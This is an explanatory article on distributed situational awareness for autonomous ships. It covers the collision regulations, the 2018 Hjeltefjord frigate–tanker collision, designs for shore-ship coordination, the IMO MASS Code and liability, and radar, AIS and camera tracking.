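# Distributed situational awareness for autonomous ships under the collision regulations

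## The collision rules and who watches the traffic

Distributed situational awareness for autonomous ships is a field of maritime engineering that deals with traffic no single party can see in full. An autonomous ship has its own sensors and charts, the crewed ships around it have theirs, and people ashore monitor the same water on their own screens. Researchers have proposed a shared layer that would receive these partial pictures, compare them and send guidance to ships, such as a recommendation to slow down or not to overtake. The guidance must comply with the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (the COLREGs), which apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters navigable by seagoing ships.

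### The parties

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can operate to some degree without human control. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four degrees of autonomy distinguished by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. In the first, seafarers on board run the ship with some automated help. In the second, people elsewhere control the ship but seafarers remain on board, and in the third nobody is on board. In the fourth, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself. A ship can move between degrees during a voyage, for instance by crossing the open sea automatically and coming under close human oversight near port.

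On a crewed ship, an officer of the watch is in charge of navigation, assisted by lookouts and usually a helmsman. In difficult coastal waters a pilot with local knowledge joins them, but the master remains fully responsible for the ship. The bridge team looks out of the window and uses radar, an electronic chart and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed.

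A remote operations centre is a place from which people monitor or control one or more ships. It is normally ashore, but *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) quotes an IMO definition that also allows it to be on a crewed vessel. The review distinguishes remote control, in which the operator handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the ship navigates itself while the operator watches. Some supervising operators assess the incoming information and decide for themselves whether to take over. Others stand by until the system requests help, so they depend on the system to detect trouble.

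A vessel traffic service (VTS) is responsible for a stretch of water rather than for particular ships. Its operators, who work ashore for a public authority, monitor the traffic and inform, advise, warn or instruct ships. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019), the Norwegian service had three forms in 2019: information to support decisions on board, close navigational assistance to a single ship, and traffic organisation, which means planning movements to prevent dangerous situations. Its operators also gave ships permission to enter the area or leave port. They worked mainly from radar, AIS and radio, with cameras at only a few places.

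### The rules in plain words

Some of the COLREGs apply in any visibility, others apply only while ships are in sight of one another, and Rule 19 covers ships that cannot see each other in or near fog, heavy rain or similar conditions. Countries may add rules for their own inland waters. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), for example, combines the international text with the United States inland rules and marks the differences.

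Rule 2 holds owners, masters and crews responsible for breaking the rules and for neglecting any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen or the special circumstances, so following the other rules exactly is not always a defence. It also permits them to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

Rule 5 of *COLREG* (2026), the IMO's current edition, requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate", to allow a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. Under Rule 7, a ship must use all available means to judge that risk and must assume that it exists if there is any doubt. The traditional test is the compass bearing. If the bearing of an approaching ship hardly changes, the two ships will probably collide. Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially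 scanty radar information.

Rule 8 requires action to avoid a collision to be positive, early and consistent with good seamanship. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice at once, by eye or on radar, which rules out a string of small adjustments. A ship that needs more time to assess the situation should slow down or stop.

Rule 9 requires ships in a narrow channel or fairway to keep as close to the starboard (right-hand) edge as is safe and practicable. Small craft, sailing vessels and vessels engaged in fishing must not impede a ship that can only navigate safely inside the channel.

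Rules 13 to 15 sort encounters between ships in sight of one another:

- Overtaking (Rule 13): the overtaking ship keeps clear. At night a ship is overtaking if it comes up from a direction in which it can see the other's sternlight but neither of its sidelights. It stays the overtaking ship, whatever the later change of bearing, until it is past and clear.
- Head-on (Rule 14): two power-driven ships meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard, and so pass port side to port side.
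- Crossing (Rule 15): of two power-driven ships, the one with the other on its own starboard side keeps clear, and avoids crossing ahead of the other if it can.

These three rules are older than the 1972 convention. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) described them as substantially the same as the rules then in force.

The give-way ship must keep clear of the other ship, and Rule 16 obliges it to take early and substantial action to do so. Under Rule 17, the other ship, called the stand-on ship, must at first hold its course and speed so that its movement is predictable. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, and must do so once the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The stand-on ship therefore needs information about the give-way ship's intentions as well as its position.

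Rule 18 sets priorities by type of vessel. A power-driven ship under way keeps clear of vessels that are not under command (unable to manoeuvre as the rules require, for example after an engine failure), restricted in their ability to manoeuvre by their work, fishing, or under sail. Sailing vessels keep clear of the first three. Special provisions protect ships whose draught confines them to deep water. The overtaking and narrow-channel rules override these priorities.

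In restricted visibility, no ship has the role of give-way or stand-on ship. Every ship must proceed at a safe speed with its engines ready. A ship that detects another by radar alone must decide whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, act in good time. Rule 19 discourages turning to port for a ship ahead, unless that ship is being overtaken, and turning towards a ship abeam or astern.

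All of this presupposes human judgement. Margat and Stadermann observe in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels* that the rules assume a crew on board, and that wording general enough to fit most situations cannot be translated directly into algorithms. Legal writers generally accept that sensors could do the work of "sight and hearing" under Rule 5, but some want the rule amended first, while others think interpretation is enough. In its review, the IMO concluded that the most autonomous ships would require changes to the COLREGs, including to the role of the master and the responsibility of the remote operator.

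Good seamanship is harder to define than the lookout. Rule 8 refers to it and several other rules depend on it, but it has no universally accepted definition. Margat and Stadermann report a survey in which seafarers ranked safety on board as its most important element, though answers varied by age, position and type of vessel. Two classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards for ships, describe it in their guidelines on autonomous vessels as a duty of the remote operators. This leaves open how a ship should exercise good seamanship when it decides alone and the operator steps in only in exceptional cases.

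The encounter rules are also written mostly for pairs of ships. Suppose a ship has one vessel approaching from starboard and another from port, both on collision courses. It has to give way to the first, probably by turning, while holding its course and speed for the second. The COLREGs contain no procedure for ranking these two duties, so the officer relies on Rule 2 and experience.

### Three levels of awareness

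Applying any of these rules requires situational awareness. Mica Endsley, who first studied it among air traffic controllers, divided it into three levels: perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

A night crossing illustrates the three abilities. An officer sees two white masthead lights and a red sidelight on the starboard bow (perception). The officer concludes that a large power-driven ship is showing its port side and crossing from starboard, so the officer's own ship must give way (comprehension). Because the bearing has stayed the same for several minutes, the officer predicts that the ships will collide unless one of them acts (projection). An error in comprehension makes the projection unreliable, even if the officer saw the lights clearly. Song and colleagues use the same three abilities to define awareness for a seafarer or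 an autonomous system.

Accident Investigation Board Norway distinguishes shared awareness from accurate awareness, because a whole team can agree on a picture that is wrong. It also cites a 2018 study by Valaker, Hærem and Bakken, which found that understanding and projection explained team performance better than perception did, and that teams had more trouble combining them at a distance than face to face. The study concerned counterterrorism, so it is only indirect evidence for shipping, but the finding about distance is relevant because ships and shore stations nearly always work apart.

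### The Helge Ingstad and the Sola TS

Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad and the oil tanker Sola TS collided in the Hjeltefjord, north of Bergen, inside the area that Fedje VTS monitors. Neither ship was autonomous. The night was dark but clear, the sea was calm, and the frigate, the tanker and the VTS all had working radar. Seven people on the frigate suffered minor injuries, and the ship ran aground and eventually sank. Accident Investigation Board Norway reconstructed the events from interviews, radio and radar recordings and navigation data. The frigate carried no voyage data recorder, so the account of what its bridge team believed rests largely on their own statements.

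The frigate was heading south at 17 to 18 knots with its AIS set to receive but not transmit, which had become normal practice in the Navy after 2014. At 02:38 its officer of the watch telephoned Fedje VTS and gave the planned route. The VTS operator logged the call but forgot the normally routine step of plotting the frigate on radar. Its echo on the screen therefore had no name and no line showing its course and speed.

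At 03:45 the pilot on the Sola TS reported by radio that the loaded tanker was leaving the Sture oil terminal. The VTS operator acknowledged the message and zoomed in on the terminal. Three northbound ships were visible to the south, and the operator concluded that the tanker had enough time to turn. The frigate was five to six nautical miles to the north, outside the zoomed image. The operator did not announce the tanker's departure to other traffic because he or she believed the situation needed no intervention.

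On the frigate, two officers were then starting their watch handover, and nobody registered the pilot's message. The officers noticed a brightly lit object near the terminal, discussed whether it was a quay, a fish farm or a platform, and both became certain that it was stationary. The mistake was understandable at first, because the tanker was moving very slowly and the terminal's lights were behind it. The tanker's forward deck lights, left on for crew securing equipment, also made its navigation lights hard to see. On a later observation voyage with a sister frigate, people who knew what to look for could pick out the sidelights only through binoculars. The tanker's operating company disputes this, maintaining that the lights were visible at a sufficient distance.

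The officers had decided that the object was fixed, so they did not track it on radar, and the frigate's system gave no collision alarms for untracked targets. The bridge team acknowledged five alarms between 03:56 and 03:59, all for ships on the port side, which the new officer of the watch was already following. The helmsman had recognised the lights as a ship's but assumed that the officers knew.

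The tanker's pilot could see the frigate and was probably convinced that the frigate's crew could see the tanker. At 03:57:25, with about 2,720 metres between the ships, the pilot asked the master for the approaching vessel's AIS data, but there was none. The pilot then asked the VTS, where the operator had only an unidentified echo. At 03:58:54 the operator plotted it and saw that the two ships were on course to collide. The tanker flashed a signalling lamp, which its own deck lights obscured, and began a ten-degree turn to starboard. Seconds later the frigate started to edge to port because its officer wanted more room from the tanker, which the officer thought was a stationary object.

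At 03:59:47 the VTS operator remembered the frigate's telephone call and gave the pilot the frigate's name. The pilot immediately called the frigate and told it to turn to starboard. The officer thought the caller was on one of the northbound ships and refused, because the turn would have taken the frigate closer to the lights. The operator heard the reply, could not make sense of it and hesitated to intervene. The ships collided at 04:01:15.

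If this was a crossing, the frigate had the tanker on its starboard side and had to keep clear. If it was a head-on meeting, both ships had to turn to starboard. Either way, a turn to starboard was the natural action for the frigate, and Rule 8 discourages the series of small turns to port that it made instead. But the officer was not applying these rules to the tanker, having not realised it was there.

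Most of the missing facts were already known to someone nearby:

| Fact | Who had it | Who needed it | Why it did not get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tanker had left the terminal | Pilot and VTS, from 03:45 | Frigate's officers | They were occupied with the handover, and the VTS did not repeat the news |
| The lit object was a ship | Helmsman; the outgoing officer had at some point read the name "Sola TS" on AIS | Incoming officer | The helmsman assumed it was known; the name was either not mentioned or not taken in |
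| The southbound ship was the Helge Ingstad | VTS log, from 02:40 | Tanker's pilot | The frigate sent no AIS signal, and the operator had neither plotted nor remembered it |
| The ships were on course to collide | VTS operator, from 03:58:54 | Frigate's officer | The operator first called the frigate at 04:00:44 |
| The frigate took the tanker for a fixed object | Frigate's officer | Pilot and VTS | The officer mentioned a "platform" on the radio, but neither listener saw what this meant |

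The last row matters most for a system that compares pictures. The tanker was broadcasting its position by AIS, and the frigate's officers had placed a stationary object at the same spot, but nobody was able to compare the two. Accident Investigation Board Norway cites research that found radio conveys clear facts well but is poor at turning ambiguous ones into a common understanding. The pilot's instruction by radio was clear enough, but it gave the officer no reason to doubt the existing picture. The investigators thought the frigate's team would probably have recognised the danger sooner if the pilot had identified the caller as the tanker Sola TS, outbound from Sture and on a collision course.

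The investigators also suspect that AIS and electronic charts have led seafarers and VTS operators to expect that everyone has a complete overview of the traffic, which makes passing on information seem unnecessary. More automatic alerts would not necessarily have solved the problem. The frigate's system could track targets automatically, but crews normally switched this off near the coast because it produced so many pointless alarms. The VTS had a similar function, which the Norwegian Coastal Administration had judged unsuitable for operational use.

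The investigators calculated that full starboard rudder could have prevented the collision up to 38 seconds before impact. After the VTS operator saw the danger on the screen, there were therefore only 103 seconds to identify the frigate, reach its officer, correct the officer's understanding of the situation and turn the rudder.

The engineering task is to do this work earlier and more reliably. That means combining the traffic pictures from ships and people ashore, finding the contradictions that matter, and giving the right party advice that complies with the COLREGs and accounts for other ships nearby. The advice must also include enough of the reasoning to change the mind of someone who is confident but wrong.

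## Deciding what each party must know and who may advise

To build a system that compares traffic pictures, engineers must first decide who gathers which information, where the comparison happens and whether a ship must act on the result. Researchers have proposed a shared layer between ships and shore, autonomous ships that call a remote operator when they need help, and ships that negotiate directly with one another.

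### The Delft framework

The shared layer has its most explicit form in a framework from Delft University of Technology. In *Distributed Situational Awareness for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in Mixed Waterborne Transport*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) describe five components:

- Data: the basic information that all the other components use. A "knowledge map" from the group's earlier work processes and combines it.
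- Individual awareness: the picture on board each ship, autonomous or crewed. Sensors and other onboard systems supply the ship's position, speed, course and surroundings, so that it can anticipate threats and adjust its behaviour.
- Operator awareness, which the authors call "authority-based": the picture held by VTS operators, staff of remote operations centres and employees of the agency that manages the fairway. They follow ship movements, weather, hazards and regulations.
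- Shared layer, which the authors call "distributed SA": software that takes in the pictures from ships and operators, looks for inconsistencies and works out what the ships should do. It considers the COLREGs and local navigation law, and also the safety of traffic in the wider area.
- Guidance: the messages that the layer sends to ships, for example to change course or speed.

Data goes both to the ships, which use it to form their own pictures, and directly to the shared layer. The ships and operators then send their pictures to the layer and receive guidance back. In the paper's two illustrative scripted encounters, these pictures include positions, the autonomous ship's planned manoeuvre, the crewed ship's expectation of what the other ship will do, and the VTS operator's knowledge of the rules and surrounding traffic.

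An autonomous ship's plan already exists as data and is easy to transmit, but the paper does not explain how a captain's expectation, which exists only in the captain's head, would reach the software. This gap matters because the officers of the Helge Ingstad had not entered their mistaken belief about the tanker into any system.

The framework's main strength is that one component has access to two pictures that contradict each other. It can also bring in an operator's wider view when two ships are occupied with each other and overlook a third. Its weakness is that it depends on what the parties report. If an operator's picture is wrong, the layer may turn the error into guidance for several ships at once. In both of the paper's encounters, the VTS operator is right and the autonomous ship changes its plan, so they don't show how the layer would handle a mistaken operator, such as the one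 at Fedje.

The paper gives no procedure for a lost link. A ship that lost contact with the layer would still have its sensors and the COLREGs, much as ships do today. A partial failure could be more dangerous. If no message arrives, the ship cannot determine whether the layer has found no contradiction or has stopped receiving data. The layer might also keep comparing the last known position of a ship that has since turned. Time stamps on every report and a regular signal confirming the connection would reduce both risks.

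### A ship that asks for help

*Autonomous Surface Vessel with Remote Human on the Loop* (Dittmann, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the existing rules for keeping a watch in the STCW Convention, the international treaty on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers. It discusses how an autonomous ship and a remote control centre could meet these requirements together. The onboard system tracks the state of the vessel, its surroundings, defects and navigational difficulties, and shares this information with the centre. The system does much of the routine navigation, and a person ashore assists in situations it cannot handle alone.

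This arrangement has a simpler chain of command than the Delft framework, because the person who receives the call works for the ship. Designers can use the watchkeeping rules as a starting list of what that person must know. Since most ships will need no help most of the time, one operator can look after several ships.

The ship's software has to detect that it needs help, and it may fail to. If it classified a slow tanker as a platform with high confidence, it would be no more likely to request help than the officers of the Helge Ingstad were. An operator who sees only what the ship's system reports has little chance of catching such an error.

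The operator may also be unprepared. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) expects one person to oversee several ships on long ocean passages, and notes the problem that an alarm may suddenly call on an idle operator. That person has to work out which ship raised the alarm, what is around it and what the system has already tried. Even the VTS operator at Fedje, who was on duty and talking to the tanker's pilot, had too little time.

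When the link fails, this design loses its human safeguard. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe suggests covering short interruptions by running an updated copy of the ship's software in the control centre. The copy would carry on from the last data it received, so the operator could follow what the ship was probably doing. But it could not show a fishing boat that appeared after the link failed, and the operator could not send commands. In a longer interruption, the ship has to reach a safe condition without help.

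### Ships that coordinate directly

Ships can also tell each other what they intend to do, without going through a centre. In their review, *Collaborative collision avoidance for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Akdağ, Solnør and Johansen (2022) found that very few proposals for collision avoidance considered any exchange of information between ships, and that most of those covered only autonomous ships using AIS.

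*Asynchronous distributed collision avoidance with intention consensus for inland autonomous ships* (Tran, Lauvås and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method of negotiation. Each ship plans a short distance ahead, exchanges intentions with the others, carries out the beginning of its plan and then plans again. The alternating direction method of multipliers, a mathematical technique, splits the joint problem into parts that the ships can solve separately. Broadly, each ship proposes a plan, compares it with the others' proposals and revises it under a growing penalty for disagreement, so that the plans move closer together over several rounds. The method is also designed to make the ships follow waterway traffic regulations.

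In the simpler version of the method, the ships must complete each round together, so one late message can delay them all. The asynchronous version removes this requirement. Under certain conditions, the negotiation in the simpler version is guaranteed to settle eventually, but this may not happen before the ships meet, and the resulting plan may be better than similar plans but not the best overall.

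In *A Decentralized Negotiation Protocol for Collaborative Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Tran, Lauvås and colleagues propose a way for ships with different collision-avoidance algorithms to negotiate. Crewed ships are harder to include. In *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic*, Mahipala, Tran and colleagues added a probabilistic model of how a crewed ship responds, so that autonomous ships could take its likely behaviour into account. They tested this only in simulation.

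In direct negotiation, each ship states its own intentions, which it knows better than any other source. Negotiating directly also avoids the delay and single point of failure of a centre. But nobody outside the negotiation checks the result. Two ships might agree on turns that suit them both but endanger a third ship that is not taking part. Even if the negotiation works as intended, the two ships could be relying on the same mistaken belief about the third.

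The effect of a broken link depends on what the ships can find out without it. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an extreme case, an experiment in which software agents learned by trial and error to steer two ships and to compose their own messages. The messages turned out to contain the sender's location, which the other ship could not obtain in any other way. A real ship without the link would still have radar and a lookout, so it would mainly lose information about the other ship's intentions.

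If a negotiation is interrupted halfway, one ship may start to act on a plan that the other never confirmed. The protocol therefore needs a default, and the COLREGs are the obvious choice because both ships and any crewed ships nearby already know them.

### What "distributed" awareness means

Human performance researchers disagree about where situational awareness resides when several parties contribute to it. Endsley and Jones, whom Song and colleagues cite, defined distributed awareness in 2001 as awareness within teams whose members are separated by distance, time or obstacles. On this view, awareness belongs to people, and separation makes it harder to maintain. Team members need the same understanding only of the matters on which their tasks overlap.

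Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues treat distributed awareness as a property of the whole system, including its equipment. No member has or needs the complete picture. Members' pictures can differ with their tasks as long as they are compatible, and the system works well when each fact reaches, in time, the member who needs it. In a 2022 article, Salmon and Katherine Plant extended the idea from individuals and teams to technologies and whole societies.

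The Hjeltefjord collision gives some support to both sides. The frigate's name was in the VTS log while the tanker's pilot was asking for it. Because the operator had forgotten the frigate's call, a study of only what each person had in mind could easily miss this, but an analysis of the whole system would include the log. However, the name became useful only when the operator remembered it and connected it with the echo on the screen. It would be misleading to call the system aware of the frigate merely because it stored the name.

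The two views lead to different decisions about what to share. A designer who follows Endsley and Jones would list the questions the parties have in common and check that they would all give the same answers. In a crossing, these questions include which ships are involved, whether there is a risk of collision and which ship gives way. A designer who follows Stanton and Salmon would ask what each party needs for its next task. The frigate's officer needed to know that the lights ahead belonged to a tanker under way and on a collision course, but did not need the whole VTS display.

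The two views differ less in practice than in theory, because neither requires identical pictures of the situation. In a crossing, the give-way ship should plan to turn while the stand-on ship plans to hold its course. These different plans are harmless as long as both ships agree on which ship must give way.

The Delft paper uses "distributed" in yet another way, as the name of a software layer meant to unify the parties' pictures. If that meant giving everyone the same complete picture, it would require more data and more of each person's attention, and one error could mislead every party. It would also make contradictions harder to find. Once the layer has merged the officer's platform with the tanker's AIS position, it can't report that the two conflict unless it has kept the originals. The paper's examples are more selective than its stated aim. In them, the layer collects several pictures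 and then sends one ship a short message about one manoeuvre, which is close to what Stanton and Salmon would recommend. A workable layer would probably keep the pictures separate, require agreement about roles and risk, and tolerate most other differences.

### What the shore may tell a ship

A correct message can still cause trouble if the ship does not know how much force it has. IMO's *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) Standard Phrases* recommend that any VTS message to a vessel should make clear whether it contains information, advice, a warning or an instruction. The same distinctions would suit a shared layer:

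| Type of message | What the ship does with it | How a shared layer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Takes the facts into account | "The lights ahead belong to a tanker under way" |
| Warning | Attends to the danger at once and decides how to respond | "You are on a collision course with the tanker" |
| Advice | Decides whether to follow the recommendation | "Reduce speed and let the sailing vessel cross first" |
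| Instruction | Complies, unless it has safety reasons not to, which it reports | "Do not overtake in this channel" |

An instruction requires legal authority, which comes from the state that runs the VTS, so a software layer could send instructions only on behalf of a VTS that had the power to give them. A layer run by a shipping company or a software supplier could give other companies' ships only information, warnings and advice. The Delft paper does not settle this point. It describes the layer's messages as recommendations, but in one of its examples the layer instructs the autonomous ship not to overtake.

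Even an instruction from shore leaves the handling of the ship to those on board. According to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*, its early VTS guidelines left decisions about navigation and manoeuvring with the master. IMO replaced those guidelines in 1997 and adopted the current version in 2021. The 1997 version added that instructions should specify a result and leave the execution to the ship. Under that version, a VTS could tell a ship not to enter the channel before a tanker has left, but should not order it to steer a particular course.

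The Delft framework places remote operations centres and VTS in the same category, although a remote operator may be in command of a ship and a VTS operator never is. A VTS operator may also be dealing with dozens of ships whose interests conflict. The layer should therefore record who supplied each operator picture as well as what it contained.

Rule 2 of the COLREGs reinforces the ship's responsibility because it does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution on outside advice. Its exception for immediate danger would not allow a stand-on ship to alter course on a shared layer's advice merely to keep traffic moving. But a ship may not disregard guidance altogether, because Rules 5 and 7 require it to use the available means, which would include messages from a shared layer.

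### The MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee has adopted a code specifically for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) dates the session to 13–22 May. The Code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, and its provisions state what "should" happen. It covers cargo ships of more than 500 gross tons on international voyages, according to *MASS Code*, an article from IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers. It excludes warships, so it would not have covered a frigate like the Helge Ingstad.

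Under the Code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the mode. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, though only one at a time. Before taking over, a new master should have enough time and information to establish situational awareness, which the Code defines by the same three levels as Endsley.

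Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the STCW Convention requires, with extra training for remote work. They should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions and override it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Only one place should control a ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show which place has control. These provisions require more of operators than the call-for-help design might suggest, because operators should always be prepared to take over an autonomous function.

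The Code addresses a lost connection through a fallback state, a predefined condition that the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. The ship's operator should monitor the link, prioritize the most important data when capacity falls and have measures ready for a disconnection, including a fallback state where necessary. In that state, the ship should avoid harming people, other ships or the environment until normal operation resumes. If a security incident has cut the link, the ship should remain in a fallback state until it has secure communications again.

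The designers and the flag state, the country that registers the ship, choose the fallback state. Stopping may be reasonable in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel. A ship that has lost its link but can still steer and stop does not obviously qualify for the priority that Rule 18 gives to vessels "not under command", and the Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

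The Code adds little to the existing rules on collision avoidance. Autonomous ships should comply with the COLREGs, take timely action and avoid creating another situation with an intolerable risk. The last provision addresses the problem in the Delft paper's encounter with three ships, where a manoeuvre that is correct for one vessel brings the autonomous ship too close to another.

The Code has no separate category for a shared layer, and it treats a VTS as a third party outside the operation of the ship. But its definition of control actions is broad enough to include acquiring and analysing information, and the document describing how a ship operates should identify every system that takes part in a control action. A ship that relied on a shared layer would therefore probably have to declare it in that document. The ship's certificates, however, cover only the ship and the remote operations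 centres. IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, by Liam Talbot, warns against assessing the ship, the communications, the remote centre and outside information services one by one, because problems may lie in the connections between them.

### Who answers for a wrong message

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is crossing a harbour approach at night while its master supervises it from a remote operations centre. A crewed ferry is approaching from starboard, so the cargo ship must keep clear. The VTS runs a shared layer that has an outdated position for the ferry. The layer calculates that the ferry will pass safely and advises the cargo ship to hold its course and speed.

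If the cargo ship follows the advice and collides with the ferry, it has broken Rules 15 and 16, because the message was only advice and the ship's own radar should have shown that the ferry's bearing was not changing. The MASS Code makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation, but this does not decide who pays or whether anyone has committed an offence. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, separates the master's operational responsibility from the accountability of those who make and run the software, and both from legal liability, which the Code leaves open.

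The master's position depends on what he or she could have done. With several minutes' notice, a view of the radar and the layer's reasons on the screen, the master could have rejected the advice. If the ship's software accepted the advice automatically and the screen showed only the revised plan a few seconds before the collision, the master had little control. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a capability gap, in which someone bears the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to exercise it. An inquiry would then have to examine the company that allowed the ship to accept outside guidance without review.

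It would also look at the layer. The Code recommends that software be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, so investigators should be able to establish who allowed an old position to be presented as current. Whether the ferry's owner could claim against the VTS authority would depend on national law. For the cargo ship, the nearest precedent is pilotage. The 1910 Brussels convention on collisions, which many maritime countries apply, holds a ship liable even when a compulsory pilot was at fault. A court might treat a ship that followed a shared layer the same way, although the layer, unlike a pilot, is not on board.

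An instruction to hold course would shift more of the blame to the VTS, because the ship would have a duty to comply. It would probably not clear the ship entirely, since an approaching ferry on a steady bearing is a good safety reason to refuse.

Now suppose the cargo ship ignores the advice and turns to starboard to pass behind the ferry, as the COLREGs would lead it to do. This would normally prevent a collision, but the layer expected the cargo ship to hold its course and has also advised the ferry to slow down. The ferry does so, and the cargo ship hits its stern. The cargo ship chose a proper manoeuvre, though investigators would still ask whether it kept watching the ferry and could have stopped. The ferry, as the stand-on ship, should at first have held its speed, and its master is responsible for following bad advice. The layer's operator contributed by giving the ferry advice that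 was safe only if the cargo ship followed the advice it was given.

A reply from the cargo ship could have prevented this second collision. When a shared layer coordinates several ships, each ship must therefore accept or decline its guidance, and the layer must warn the others when one declines. The existing duty to report a refusal of a VTS instruction serves part of this purpose.

In either case, the division of blame would depend on the records. The MASS Code recommends that autonomous ships and their remote centres keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Investigators would also need the layer's records, including the age of the ferry's position, the wording and time of each message, and who or what accepted it. Otherwise they would have to rely largely on people's recollections, as they did for the Helge Ingstad's bridge team.

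## Building the picture on board each ship

A shared layer can only compare what ships and operators report to it. An autonomous ship builds its report from radar echoes, radio messages and camera images. Software has to turn these into a list of nearby vessels, work out where each one is going and determine how the COLREGs apply.

### Radar, AIS, cameras and lidar

Radar measures the range and bearing of anything that reflects its pulses, whether or not the other vessel cooperates. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) sets minimum requirements for radars installed since July 2008. In clear conditions, a radar 15 metres above the sea should detect a ship of more than 5,000 gross tons at 11 nautical miles, but need only detect a ten-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3 to 3.4 nautical miles. Bearings should be accurate to within one degree,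 and ranges to within 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater. Two small objects at the same range may merge into one echo if they are less than 2.5 degrees apart, which is about 120 metres at 1.5 nautical miles.

Waves and rain produce unwanted echoes, and rain also weakens the echo from a ship. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that calculates how much rain and fog reduce an echo's strength relative to receiver noise. The range error is inversely proportional to the square root of that ratio. Even in clear air, an echo from twice as far away is sixteen times weaker, so the range error is four times larger. These figures come from radar equations, not from measurements at sea.

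AIS reports another ship's identity and the position given by that ship's satellite receiver, so the position is no less accurate when the ship is far away. According to *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021), all passenger ships, cargo ships above 500 gross tons and vessels above 300 gross tons on international voyages must carry it. Many fishing boats and yachts fall outside these groups, and a ship that has AIS may not be transmitting, as happened with the Helge Ingstad. Reports can also arrive late or contain false data. Larsen and colleagues therefore recommend that a collision-avoidance system use AIS without depending on it.

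A camera can show what kind of vessel is ahead and which way it is pointing. It also measures the vessel's bearing finely. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard system that combines a camera with radar and AIS. The camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers about 63 degrees, so one degree takes up roughly 27 pixels near the centre. However, a single camera gives only a rough idea of distance and is of little use in thick fog.

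Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional outline of nearby objects. Liu and colleagues put its effective range in road vehicles at 100 to 200 metres, too short for ships that must react to each other from miles away. Lidar is better suited to harbours and quays. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026), for example, pairs a lidar with a camera on shore to follow one vessel.

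### From detections to tracks

A track is a running estimate of one vessel's position, course and speed, based on a series of detections, each of which is one observation at one moment. At each update, the tracking software predicts where the vessel should be, looks for a new detection near that place and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. Moving the estimate all the way would make every measurement error look like a change of course, but moving it too little would make the track slow to show a real turn.

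IMO expects a radar to indicate the trend of a target's motion after one minute of steady tracking and to predict the motion after three. By then, the radar's estimate of the target's true course should be accurate to within 5 degrees and its estimate of speed to within half a knot or 1%, whichever is greater, with 95% probability. IMO warns that accuracy may fall significantly when either ship manoeuvres, which is often when accuracy matters most. Trackers can also swap two vessels that pass close together, so that each track continues with the other vessel's echoes.

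The software must also work out which radar track belongs to which AIS report. The method in *NavEYE* compares latitude, longitude, speed and course. Because these have different units, it divides each difference by a typical error σ before combining them into a single number, the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(Δlatitude/σ₁)² + (Δlongitude/σ₂)² + (Δspeed/σ₃)² + (Δcourse/σ₄)²]

The typical errors are 0.005 degrees for latitude and longitude, 3 knots for speed and 3 degrees for course. Suppose a radar track lies 0.005 degrees (0.3 nautical miles) north of an AIS position, and the two differ by 1.5 knots in speed and 6 degrees in course. Then the distance D = √(1 + 0 + 0.25 + 4), or about 2.3. The system rejects pairs with a distance above 3, so this pair remains a candidate. The Hungarian algorithm then matches reports to tracks one to one, minimizing the total distance.

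Once it has a match, the system averages the two sources, giving more weight to the more accurate one. If the typical radar error is twice the AIS error, radar gets a fifth of the weight. Liu and colleagues let the assumed radar error grow with distance, so AIS counts for more when the target is far away. If one source disappears, the system extrapolates the old combined track and gradually switches to the remaining source, which prevents a sudden jump in position. It then links the track to a ship in the camera image by comparing bearings and approximate distances. A hull lower in the image is normally closer, which helps distinguish two ships on nearly the same bearing.

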